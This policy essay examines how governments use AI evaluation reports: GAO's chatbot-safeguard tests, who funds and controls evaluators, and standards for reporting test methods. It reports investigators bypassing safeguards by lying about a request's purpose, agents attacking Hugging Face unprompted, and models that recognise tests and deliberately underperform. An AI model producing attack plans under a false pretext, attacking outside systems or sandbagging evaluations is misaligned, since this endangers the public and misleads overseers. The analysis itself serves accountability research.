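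All four chatbots produced plans that GAO considered viable, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander. Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the plans still contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place.

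GAO tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan. One success in one attempt shows that someone can bypass a safeguard, but the true success rate could be just a few per cent. Readers also cannot tell which company protects its users best. GAO's summary of its method does not mention a comparison group using search engines or books, so the tests cannot show how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could already find.

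Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can obtain harmful material by lying about the purpose of a request, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Both objections have some merit. GAO withheld details to prevent misuse and shared findings with the companies on request, but outsiders have to trust its judgement that the plans would work. All four companies also reported improving their safeguards in the seven months between the tests in April and publication in November.

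On the day GAO published the report, Hassan announced that one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, in January, would cover AI risks. This was a stronger response than the British trends report got, but Hassan had commissioned GAO's work and presumably already thought the subject important. The timing also helped. GAO dated the report 16 October, before the midterm elections, and published it on 18 November, when Hassan was preparing to lead the committee.

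### What changes when a report is not a capability test

Wijk and colleagues investigated an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had already carried out without anyone asking them to. GAO studied whether the protections on products on sale would stop a determined user. Neither set out to measure the most a model can do. Officials may treat all of this as evidence that AI is dangerous, but it supports different conclusions.

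The agents attacked a real company, so readers largely don't have to infer real behaviour from a simulation. But the incident is little evidence of how often similar agents would do the same under other conditions. OpenAI had given some of them impossible tasks and had not properly isolated them, so another developer could run a similar model without the same result.

A safeguard test result should go out of date sooner than a capability result for the same model. A developer can strengthen a filter within days, while the model keeps its underlying knowledge. GAO's result might therefore no longer hold for a chatbot that could still plan an attack if someone found a new way past its protections. Capability results can also go out of date, because better tools or more tokens can raise the model's scores.

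The reports also differ in whom a government can hold responsible. A model's ability to find software flaws can be useful and may be nobody's fault. A failed safeguard or an escaped agent is more clearly the developer's fault, which gives prosecutors a possible defendant and legislators a witness to question. This may explain why the work on OpenAI and the chatbots led to hearings while the trends report did not, even if officials found all three equally credible.

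### Comparing the four reports

As with the Mythos reports, the ratings below are inferences, drawn from the contents, the authors and the public reactions.

| Report | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Highest known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute on trends | Low: no decision attached | High: repeated tests, stated limits | High in Britain | Probably cited by ministers |
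| US centre on DeepSeek | High for federal buyers | High on security, lower on political bias | Low for many foreign readers | Cited in support of existing policy |
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI's agents | High for senators, lower for California | High for the week they studied | Mixed: unpaid, but OpenAI could redact | METR testified at a Senate hearing |
| GAO on chatbot safeguards | High: a senator requested it | High that safeguards can fail, low on how often | High in Congress | Hearing announced |

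Uptake seems to have depended more on whether a reader had a use for the findings than on the report's credibility. GAO tried each chatbot only once, and the trends report drew on far more testing, yet GAO's report led directly to a planned hearing. In the DeepSeek case, American officials used the results even though the report had low legitimacy abroad, which fits the Harvard team's view that each audience judges a report for itself.

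These comparisons are only suggestive. Four reports are too few to separate the effect of salience from the effects of subject and timing, and the ratings came after the outcomes.

### Do governments just adopt what is popular and cheap?

Governments may instead choose measures that voters like and that cost industry little, then cite whichever report supports them. If so, a better report would give officials something better to cite but would rarely change their decision.

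Much of what followed these reports was easy for governments or companies to accept. Hearings and letters take up companies' time and embarrass them somewhat, but they do not delay products. Warnings about DeepSeek did not burden American developers and may have helped them sell their own models. After the Mythos evaluations, British ministers recommended security measures they already supported, and the American executive order became voluntary after industry objected. More demanding proposals have made less progress. For instance, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, but the White House's new testing framework remained officially voluntary.

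California's lawsuit is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI could lose a great deal of money if Bonta wins. The export controls that the US government imposed on two Anthropic models in June were also costly. But each measure targeted a single company, so most of the industry did not have to pay for it. The lawsuit also followed an incident, and the export controls followed a dispute with the government. Governments do sometimes impose large costs on a developer, but neither case shows that a well-made evaluation persuaded them to.

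The two explanations can both be partly right. Public opinion and industry's objections may determine which measures a government will consider, while a report may affect when the government acts and what the measure covers. Anthropic's report may have affected the American order in this way.

A useful test of whether the quality of evidence matters would compare careful reports that support expensive, unpopular measures with weak reports that support cheap, popular ones. If governments regularly adopted only the cheap measures, quality would seem to matter little. There would be evidence that it matters if careful reports sometimes won support for expensive measures and weak reports did not.

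### What GPS-Bench can add

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can use the public record to forecast what happens to AI policies. It covers 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy instruments, both proposed and in force. A model receives information from before a decision and forecasts whether the measure will pass, which groups it will affect and whether it will help or harm each of them. People annotated 679 cases for the main tests, which use only policies from 2024 onwards.

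This design could help test whether cost and political interests explain adoption. If forecasts based only on who would gain and lose were as accurate as forecasts that also used the evaluation reports, the reports would seem to add little. GPS-Bench does not make that comparison. Its models receive both earlier events and the interests of the groups involved, so a successful forecast could depend on either.

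The project also includes a backtest on eleven AI measures, a set of forecasts for decisions whose outcomes are already known. Eleven is too few to settle the question, whatever the score. A forecaster that got all eleven right could still have a true accuracy of about 72%. Sorting the measures by whether they were popular, cheap for industry and supported by a good report would give eight combinations, with fewer than two measures in each on average. One unusual case could then reverse the apparent importance of any of the three factors.

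Another weakness of forecasting past decisions is that an AI model may have learned the outcome during training, even if researchers leave it out of the prompt. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it by using models with training cut-offs before the test period. They also warn that whether a measure was adopted is correlated with its jurisdiction in their data. If most measures from one country passed and most from another failed, a forecaster could score well just by recognising the country.

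### Reports that nobody used

All the reports discussed so far drew some public reaction, which weakens any conclusion about what persuades governments. When officials ignore a report, there is no hearing, ministerial letter or news story about its influence, so researchers are much less likely to study it.

Suppose evaluators publish 100 reports, 80 of them technically careful, and governments act on ten, eight of which are careful. Then 72 of the 90 ignored reports are also careful. The share is 80% in both groups, so technical care makes no difference to uptake in this example. A researcher who studied only the ten successes would miss this and might conclude that careful testing persuades officials.

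The missing reports could also make a feature look less important than it is. For example, timing would matter a great deal if nearly all the ignored reports arrived after the relevant decision, but a researcher who saw only reports that arrived in time would have no late ones to compare them with.

Confidential work makes the count even harder. The AI Security Institute's trends report draws on research into more than 30 systems but presents mostly pooled results. Outsiders often can't tell which tests led a developer to fix a safeguard, which ones officials discussed in private and which had no effect. Developers or officials may therefore have used a result even if there was no public reaction to it.

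To reduce these problems, researchers could list every evaluation report published in a given year before checking what happened to any of them. They could then ask each report's intended readers whether they received it, what they thought of it and what they did next. Government institutes could add their unpublished evaluations to the list without revealing dangerous details by recording only the subject, date, recipient and whether a decision followed.

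## Does it matter who paid for an evaluation and who granted access?

Few officials can check a dangerous-capability test themselves, so they judge its credibility partly by who was behind it. Funding may change the result, for instance by affecting which tests the evaluators run or what they publish. It may also lower readers' trust in the result, even if the work is sound. Almost all the good evidence on both effects comes from medicine.

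### Experiments with doctors

Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* explains the design. The researchers approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 of them rated short summaries of high-, medium- and low-rigour trials of three invented drugs. In one high-rigour version, neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the new drug, and treatment lasted 36 months. In the low-rigour version, everybody knew, and treatment lasted four months.

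Each summary also had one of three endings. One did not mention funding, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, as the funder, and one named a company as the funder and added that the lead author was a consultant to it. The researchers randomly chose which of the nine combinations each doctor saw for each drug.

Rigour affected the doctors' ratings more than funding did. Strong trials had nearly eight times the odds of a higher rating for rigour that weak trials had, and nearly five times the odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug. NIH funding roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating for rigour, confidence and willingness to prescribe, compared with company funding. If half the doctors gave a company-funded trial a high rating, for example, doubling the odds would mean that two thirds gave one to the same trial with NIH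 funding.

The doctors gave less weight to company-funded trials even when the trials were large and well designed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried Kesselheim and his colleagues, who thought trials should be judged mainly on their rigour. However, distrust of companies may not explain the whole twofold gap. NIH grants are hard to win, so the agency's name may have raised trust, and some doctors may have objected more to the trial author's consulting work than to the company's funding.

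Two later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), 354 French general practitioners each read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the funder raised average confidence by 0.2 points, and naming both the funder and the authors' financial ties lowered it by 0.4. Neither change was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect a large effect, and the fuller disclosure could plausibly have lowered confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

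Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, 2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The 395 who completed the survey rated it almost equally credible whether or not it disclosed company funding (4.64 and 4.76 out of 10), although they strongly agreed, when asked afterwards, that companies can influence results. They rated it 0.81 points lower when the result favoured the new drug.

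The difference may come partly from how the studies were designed. Kesselheim's doctors rated three summaries, often with different funding statements, which could have drawn their attention to the funder. The French and Dutch doctors each saw only one summary. An official who compares a developer's report with an independent evaluator's is more like Kesselheim's doctors, while one who receives a single briefing is more like the French and Dutch doctors.

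No one seems to have run an equivalent experiment with officials reading AI evaluations. Researchers could do so cheaply by giving officials the same summary and randomly varying only the named funder. Until then, the medical evidence supports only the claim that disclosing a funder sometimes lowers trust in good work but usually matters less than visible rigour.

### Does the money change the results?

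Doctors have some reason to be suspicious of industry-funded trials. Scientific American describes a 2006 analysis by Paul Ridker and Jose Torres of heart-disease trials in three leading medical journals. The newer treatment did better in 67.2% of trials funded only by for-profit organisations, and in 49.0% of those with non-profit or government funding. In the drug trials alone, the figures were 65.5% and 39.5%.

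This gap could arise without any distortion if companies test drugs that are more likely to work. It could also arise if they compare their drugs with weak treatments or don't publish failures. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published Kesselheim's experiment, argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, analysis and fair reporting. He noted that publicly funded researchers also have careers to advance.

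Drazen's argument works best if readers can see everything that affected the result. A reader who knows all the methods and data learns little more from the funder's name, but if the researchers made choices that the reader cannot see, the funder's interests are evidence of how they may have chosen. Officials reading AI evaluations often cannot see the tasks, the failed attempts or the versions that the developer withheld, so they have good reason to ask who paid. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites a 2005 review which concluded that such conflicts act subconsciously.

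A drug company wants its drug to work, but it is harder to tell which result an AI developer would want. The developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities so that it can release the model, or a high score on a test of useful abilities so that it can sell it. Cybersecurity tests can serve either purpose. The Dutch psychiatrists' distrust of good news suggests that a developer's reassuring results might be harder to believe than its alarming ones, but critics of Claude Mythos Preview treated Anthropic's alarming results as publicity.

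### FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath concerned a high score. Epoch AI published the benchmark, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for the work.

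OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for transparency.

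In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But when OpenAI announced the original score, readers did not know that the company had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Having the answers mattered more than paying for the test, because a model trained on them could score well without being good at mathematics.

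FrontierMath does not measure a dangerous ability, but a developer could fund a biology or cyber benchmark on the same terms. Epoch AI currently states in *Support us* that it neither lobbies nor takes a position on AI policy. That is relevant to a government worried about political bias, but an evaluator that is neutral about policy can still give a funder an advantage on its test.

### What independent evaluators accept

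METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from companies. Its rule on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that free access to models created a conflicting incentive.

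Free tokens from a developer can save an evaluator a lot of money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated corporate attack, so ten attempts could use a billion. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000 for one model on one task. If the developer stopped paying for tokens, an evaluator with a limited budget might have to run fewer attempts, which would make its results less certain.

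METR publishes the names of many of its donors, who include people and institutions with interests of their own. AISI gives METR money and the European AI Office has a small contract with it, so two of the public bodies that read its work also help pay for it. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Jaan Tallinn as the source of a 2025 grant of $548,000, including matching funds. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on AI risk for years and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Someone who funds work on AI risk might welcome evidence that AI is dangerous, while an investor might prefer evidence that one company is safer than its rivals. These possible motives don't show that a donor has influenced METR's findings.

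METR promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, but the public cannot see everything. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation sorts information, including details of funding and its relationships with developers, into six levels of confidentiality. METR could not see unreleased models without keeping some information secret.

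In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a proposed standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his co-authors also include independence and access to information among their eight principles for AI audits. Treating independence and access together makes sense because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer for everything it tests.

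### Dependence without payment

A developer can influence an evaluation it does not pay for because it sets the terms of access, including whether the evaluators can turn off the model's safeguards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that the access an evaluator receives can shape the evaluator's whole method. The developer may also ask to review the draft. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval before publication. The developer also decides whether to invite the same evaluators back.

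In a letter on 9 September 2026, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period, whether it had refused them anything, and whether they had seen all the relevant logs (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). OpenAI had not paid the investigators, so his concern was access. A single letter cannot show how most officials think, but it is direct evidence from the AI field that limited access can leave a reader unsatisfied with a report even when no developer paid for it.

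#### Anthropic and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to a restricted group of organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let AISI test the model before release, although it had given access to comparable American bodies. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model.

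AISI had a lot of access to lose when Anthropic withheld a model from pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Testing after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone uses the model.

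Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision when these stories appeared. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations. It may have wanted to make testing safer before sharing a new model. It may also have been responding to pressure from the US government, which had restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June. As Ticong points out, American restrictions alone do not explain the refusal, because AISI could test Mythos 5 when that model was also limited to selected US organisations.

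There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its findings. But an evaluator can worry about losing access without proof of punishment. That worry might lead it to soften a conclusion or delay an awkward report, and readers could not easily detect either.

Brundage called the refusal a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and wanted independent testing to be mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because Washington increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI,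 according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The company was evidently still willing to give access to some outsiders of its own choosing.

#### OpenAI and its former researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them what to look for. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material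 before sharing it.

OpenAI gave a different account, saying in a statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that it fired the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not publish details that would let outsiders judge.

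OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control sensitive information, and METR could not work with developers for long if its contacts ignored their employers' rules. But if the researchers are right, the company fired people for helping an investigation it had invited. The three feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This could happen whichever account is correct, because other employees may not know which disclosures are allowed. An outside evaluator might then receive every document it requested without learning that it should have asked for another.

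### The case for trusting insiders

An evaluator could avoid these problems by having nothing to do with developers. But it would then see only what ordinary customers can see, while the developer's staff can test unfinished versions of a model for months. Barnes argued that companies' safety claims increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, and that METR therefore needs to hire people who might otherwise work for those companies.

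In a hypothetical example, 100 models have a dangerous ability and 100 do not. A developer's own team detects the ability in 90 of the dangerous models, but the company publishes 70% of those findings. An independent evaluator with the same access as the public detects it in 50 and publishes every finding. Neither raises any false alarms.

The company publishes 63 correct warnings and the outsider publishes 50. A model has a 27% chance of being dangerous if the company publishes no warning about it (37 out of 137), compared with 33% for the outsider (50 out of 150). The less honest source is therefore more informative. The outsider becomes more informative if the company publishes fewer than about 56% of its findings. An outsider with enough access to detect 80 of the dangerous models would be more informative than either.

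Officials can see that a company has an interest in the result, but not how many dangerous abilities an independent evaluator missed, so it is difficult for them to choose which report to trust. If they judge reports only by whether the evaluator looks independent, they may trust a weak test too much.

Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, lists uses for outside assessments: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise the company lacks. Outside assessments serve all three purposes better when the assessors have the same access as the company's own staff.

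### Who gives US regulators evidence?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found that companies offer little evidence in their submissions to regulators, even though they may know the most about AI. They studied 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US regulations and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. After adjusting for length, they compared each group with businesses, whose typical comment had about four citations.

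| Commenter | Citations compared with businesses | Research articles compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |

The difference between trade associations and businesses in how often they cited research articles was not statistically significant. But the associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, which may reflect a division of labour between companies and the groups that represent them.

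The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do it more. Over half of all commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. In an exploratory analysis of research articles, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not gone through peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Officials who rely on businesses' own research may therefore see more work that no independent reviewer has checked.

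This evidence shows what organisations send to regulators, not what persuades them. A company comment with few citations might contain valuable test data, and companies can also lobby officials in private. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the rule. Their study does weaken the idea that AI companies dominate public consultations by overwhelming officials with technical references.

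### Who should pay?

Four arrangements could reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they test, but each creates or leaves another dependence.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institute | Taxpayers | The government | Political pressure |
| Federally funded research centre | A government agency | The agency | Dependence on that agency |
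| Pooled levy | Developers together | An independent fund | Influence of the industry as a whole |
| Company auditor | The developer | Usually the developer | Fear of losing a client |

**State institutes** do not need a developer's money. But a government may want to promote its own industry or avoid an embarrassing finding, and it can control what its institute tests or publishes, as with the US centre. Public money also did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

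**Federally funded research centres** are organisations outside the civil service that work mainly for a US government agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department choose several existing centres to assess AI models under President Trump's June executive order. It objects that the order lets the head of the National Security Agency set the classified standards and decide which models meet them, with no outside experts to catch errors. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money.

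The extra step would take time, and the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model. A more basic problem is that the centres depend on the defence and security agencies whose judgement they would check. The centres would probably add technical credibility, but a foreign government would have little reason to see them as independent of Washington.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. Its duties would include evaluating models and helping American companies remain the trusted source of AI worldwide. These duties can conflict if an American model does badly, and foreign readers could raise the same objection they raised to the department's evaluation of DeepSeek.

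A pooled levy would break the direct financial link between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies after a set period.

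Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. A levy would remove the fear of losing one valuable client, but not the industry's shared interest in lenient tests, especially if companies could stop contributing whenever they liked. Rotating assessors also has a drawback, because each new one must learn how the company's systems work.

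The US government is now adopting a system of **company-hired auditors**. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what those controls must include.

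Auditors could see far more than an evaluator with public access, particularly if they stay for years. But a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same incentives, which is why Koivula and Tlaie want a third party to choose the auditor. The value of the AI audits will depend on whether companies can dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome finding, and whether officials can read the full report.

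None of the four arrangements gives an evaluator a right to test a model. A law could grant that right regardless of who pays. Similarly, California's attorney general could demand answers from OpenAI that the invited researchers could only request.

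## What must a report disclose about its methods?

To judge whether a test was any good, an official or a technical adviser needs an account of what the testers did, not only of who paid for the test and who controlled access to the model. Several groups of researchers have proposed what that account should contain, and their lists overlap a good deal.

### What a reader needs to know

A report should first explain who might use the model to do what harm, and why the test is a reasonable substitute for the real thing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with sample wording. Its example concerns a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who want to make a dangerous pathogen but lack laboratory skills. A test of the model's advice on failed experiments is relevant to that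 group, but much less informative about a state weapons programme, whose scientists already have the skills.

Readers also need at least one sample task with its answer, and a statement of whether the task is typical. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

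Question format can change the result. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI stated which format it used, but the designers had not yet published the format they recommended, so readers had no warning that the choice mattered.

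The report should identify the exact model version and describe the tools, prompts, token limit and number of attempts used to draw out its best performance. It should also disclose whether safeguards were active. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons gets a low score whether or not it could answer correctly, so an official can't use that score to judge what would happen if someone got past the refusal.

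A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, helps readers interpret a model's score. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Compared with published expert scores, the model did better on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison was also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A report therefore has to say who the people in the baseline were, how the testers recruited them and whether they did the same task as the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a review that found that published comparisons with humans routinely omit these details.

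A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use, for instance by refusing more often or deliberately doing badly. The report should describe how the testers checked whether the model recognised the test, perhaps by searching its written reasoning for mentions of one, and what they found. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's awareness of being tested among the things evaluators should document, but McCaslin and colleagues' checklist has no item on it.

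Testers should also say in advance which result would worry them. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skills, while a higher score means only that more testing is needed. If the testers choose the threshold after seeing the results, a developer whose model scored 62% can set it at 65%.

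The report should list what it leaves out, including tests the evaluators ran but did not publish, discarded runs, and disagreements about what the results mean. Otherwise an evaluator could run five tests and mislead readers by reporting only the two most reassuring, even if it described those two perfectly.

### How one missing detail changes the conclusion

Suppose a government has said it will restrict any model that can take over a certain simulated company network at least half the time. An evaluator reports that a new model succeeded in "30% of attempts". A minister who reads only that would conclude that the model is below the limit.

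The evaluator made ten attempts, and three succeeded. If the model's true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in ten is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. To find the lower end, the evaluator looks for the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 65%.

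The 50% limit is well inside this range, so the minister cannot tell whether the model is above or below the limit. If the evaluator had seen 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would be 21% to 40%, and the minister could reasonably conclude that the model was below the limit in this test. Another common method, the Wilson method, gives a range of 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts. This leads to the same conclusion, but the report should state which method the evaluator used.

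The interval reflects only chance variation between repeated runs of the same test. If all seven failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens while still making progress, raising the token limit might produce seven successes in ten, with an interval of 35% to 93%. A thousand more attempts at the old limit would have made the first estimate more precise without showing that the model could succeed more often with more tokens.

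Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, as long as a failure does not alert the defenders. The government should therefore specify how many attempts its limit allows.

Ten attempts on one network are also weak evidence about other networks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), deals with this second kind of uncertainty, about performance on new tasks. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. A report must disclose whether its interval describes repeated attempts at one task or performance on new tasks. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks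 can confuse different meanings of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately.

### Four proposals for better reporting

There are four main proposals for what a report should disclose. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard called STREAM. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on the circumstances of a test. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards organise results that others have already published. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for releasing the data behind each score.

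| Proposal | What evaluators would disclose | The problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 details about the threat, test, elicitation, scores, baseline and interpretation | Outsiders cannot judge how rigorous a test was |
| Audit Cards | Who tested, what and how, with what access, under what terms, and who reviewed the work | A sound test can mislead if readers do not know its context |
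| Evaluation Cards | Settings, documentation and source of each result, in a common format | Readers cannot compare scattered results or see what is missing |
| Item-level data | Each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score | A total score can hide what the test really measures |

Under STREAM, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The information must be in the report itself, because readers may not find a baseline that appears only in an earlier paper. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous test already involves, and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts, some of them in government. STREAM covers only question sets in chemistry and biology. For trials that compare people with and without AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes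 four levels of transparency and argues that researchers should make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of the work.

Staufer and colleagues would add the testers' expertise, the time and computing power they had, and their financial ties to the developer. They also want reports to list "obsolescence criteria", the changes to a model that would make a result out of date. These criteria would help an official who receives a report on one version of a model when the developer is already selling the next.

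Evaluation Cards require less work from developers, who have historically been slow to fill in new forms. Software collects existing results and flags missing information, and readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. The online guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, advises policymakers to treat poorly documented results as "claims that are hard to verify". (Evaluation Cards are unrelated to the similarly named proposal by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, for short summaries of evaluations.)

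A report should include item-level data because it can reveal patterns that total scores hide. One example comes from bAbI Task 15, a set of simple logic puzzles. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily fears. When researchers analysed 1,000 of these puzzles across many models, the puzzles fell into groups according to the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Some of the difference between models' scores therefore seems to reflect which animals they tend to name rather than how well they reason.

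STREAM fits dangerous-capability reports best, because it ties each score to a particular harm and requires testers to say what the score can rule out. It would be more useful to governments if it added Audit Cards' questions about access and time, and a check for whether the model recognised the test.

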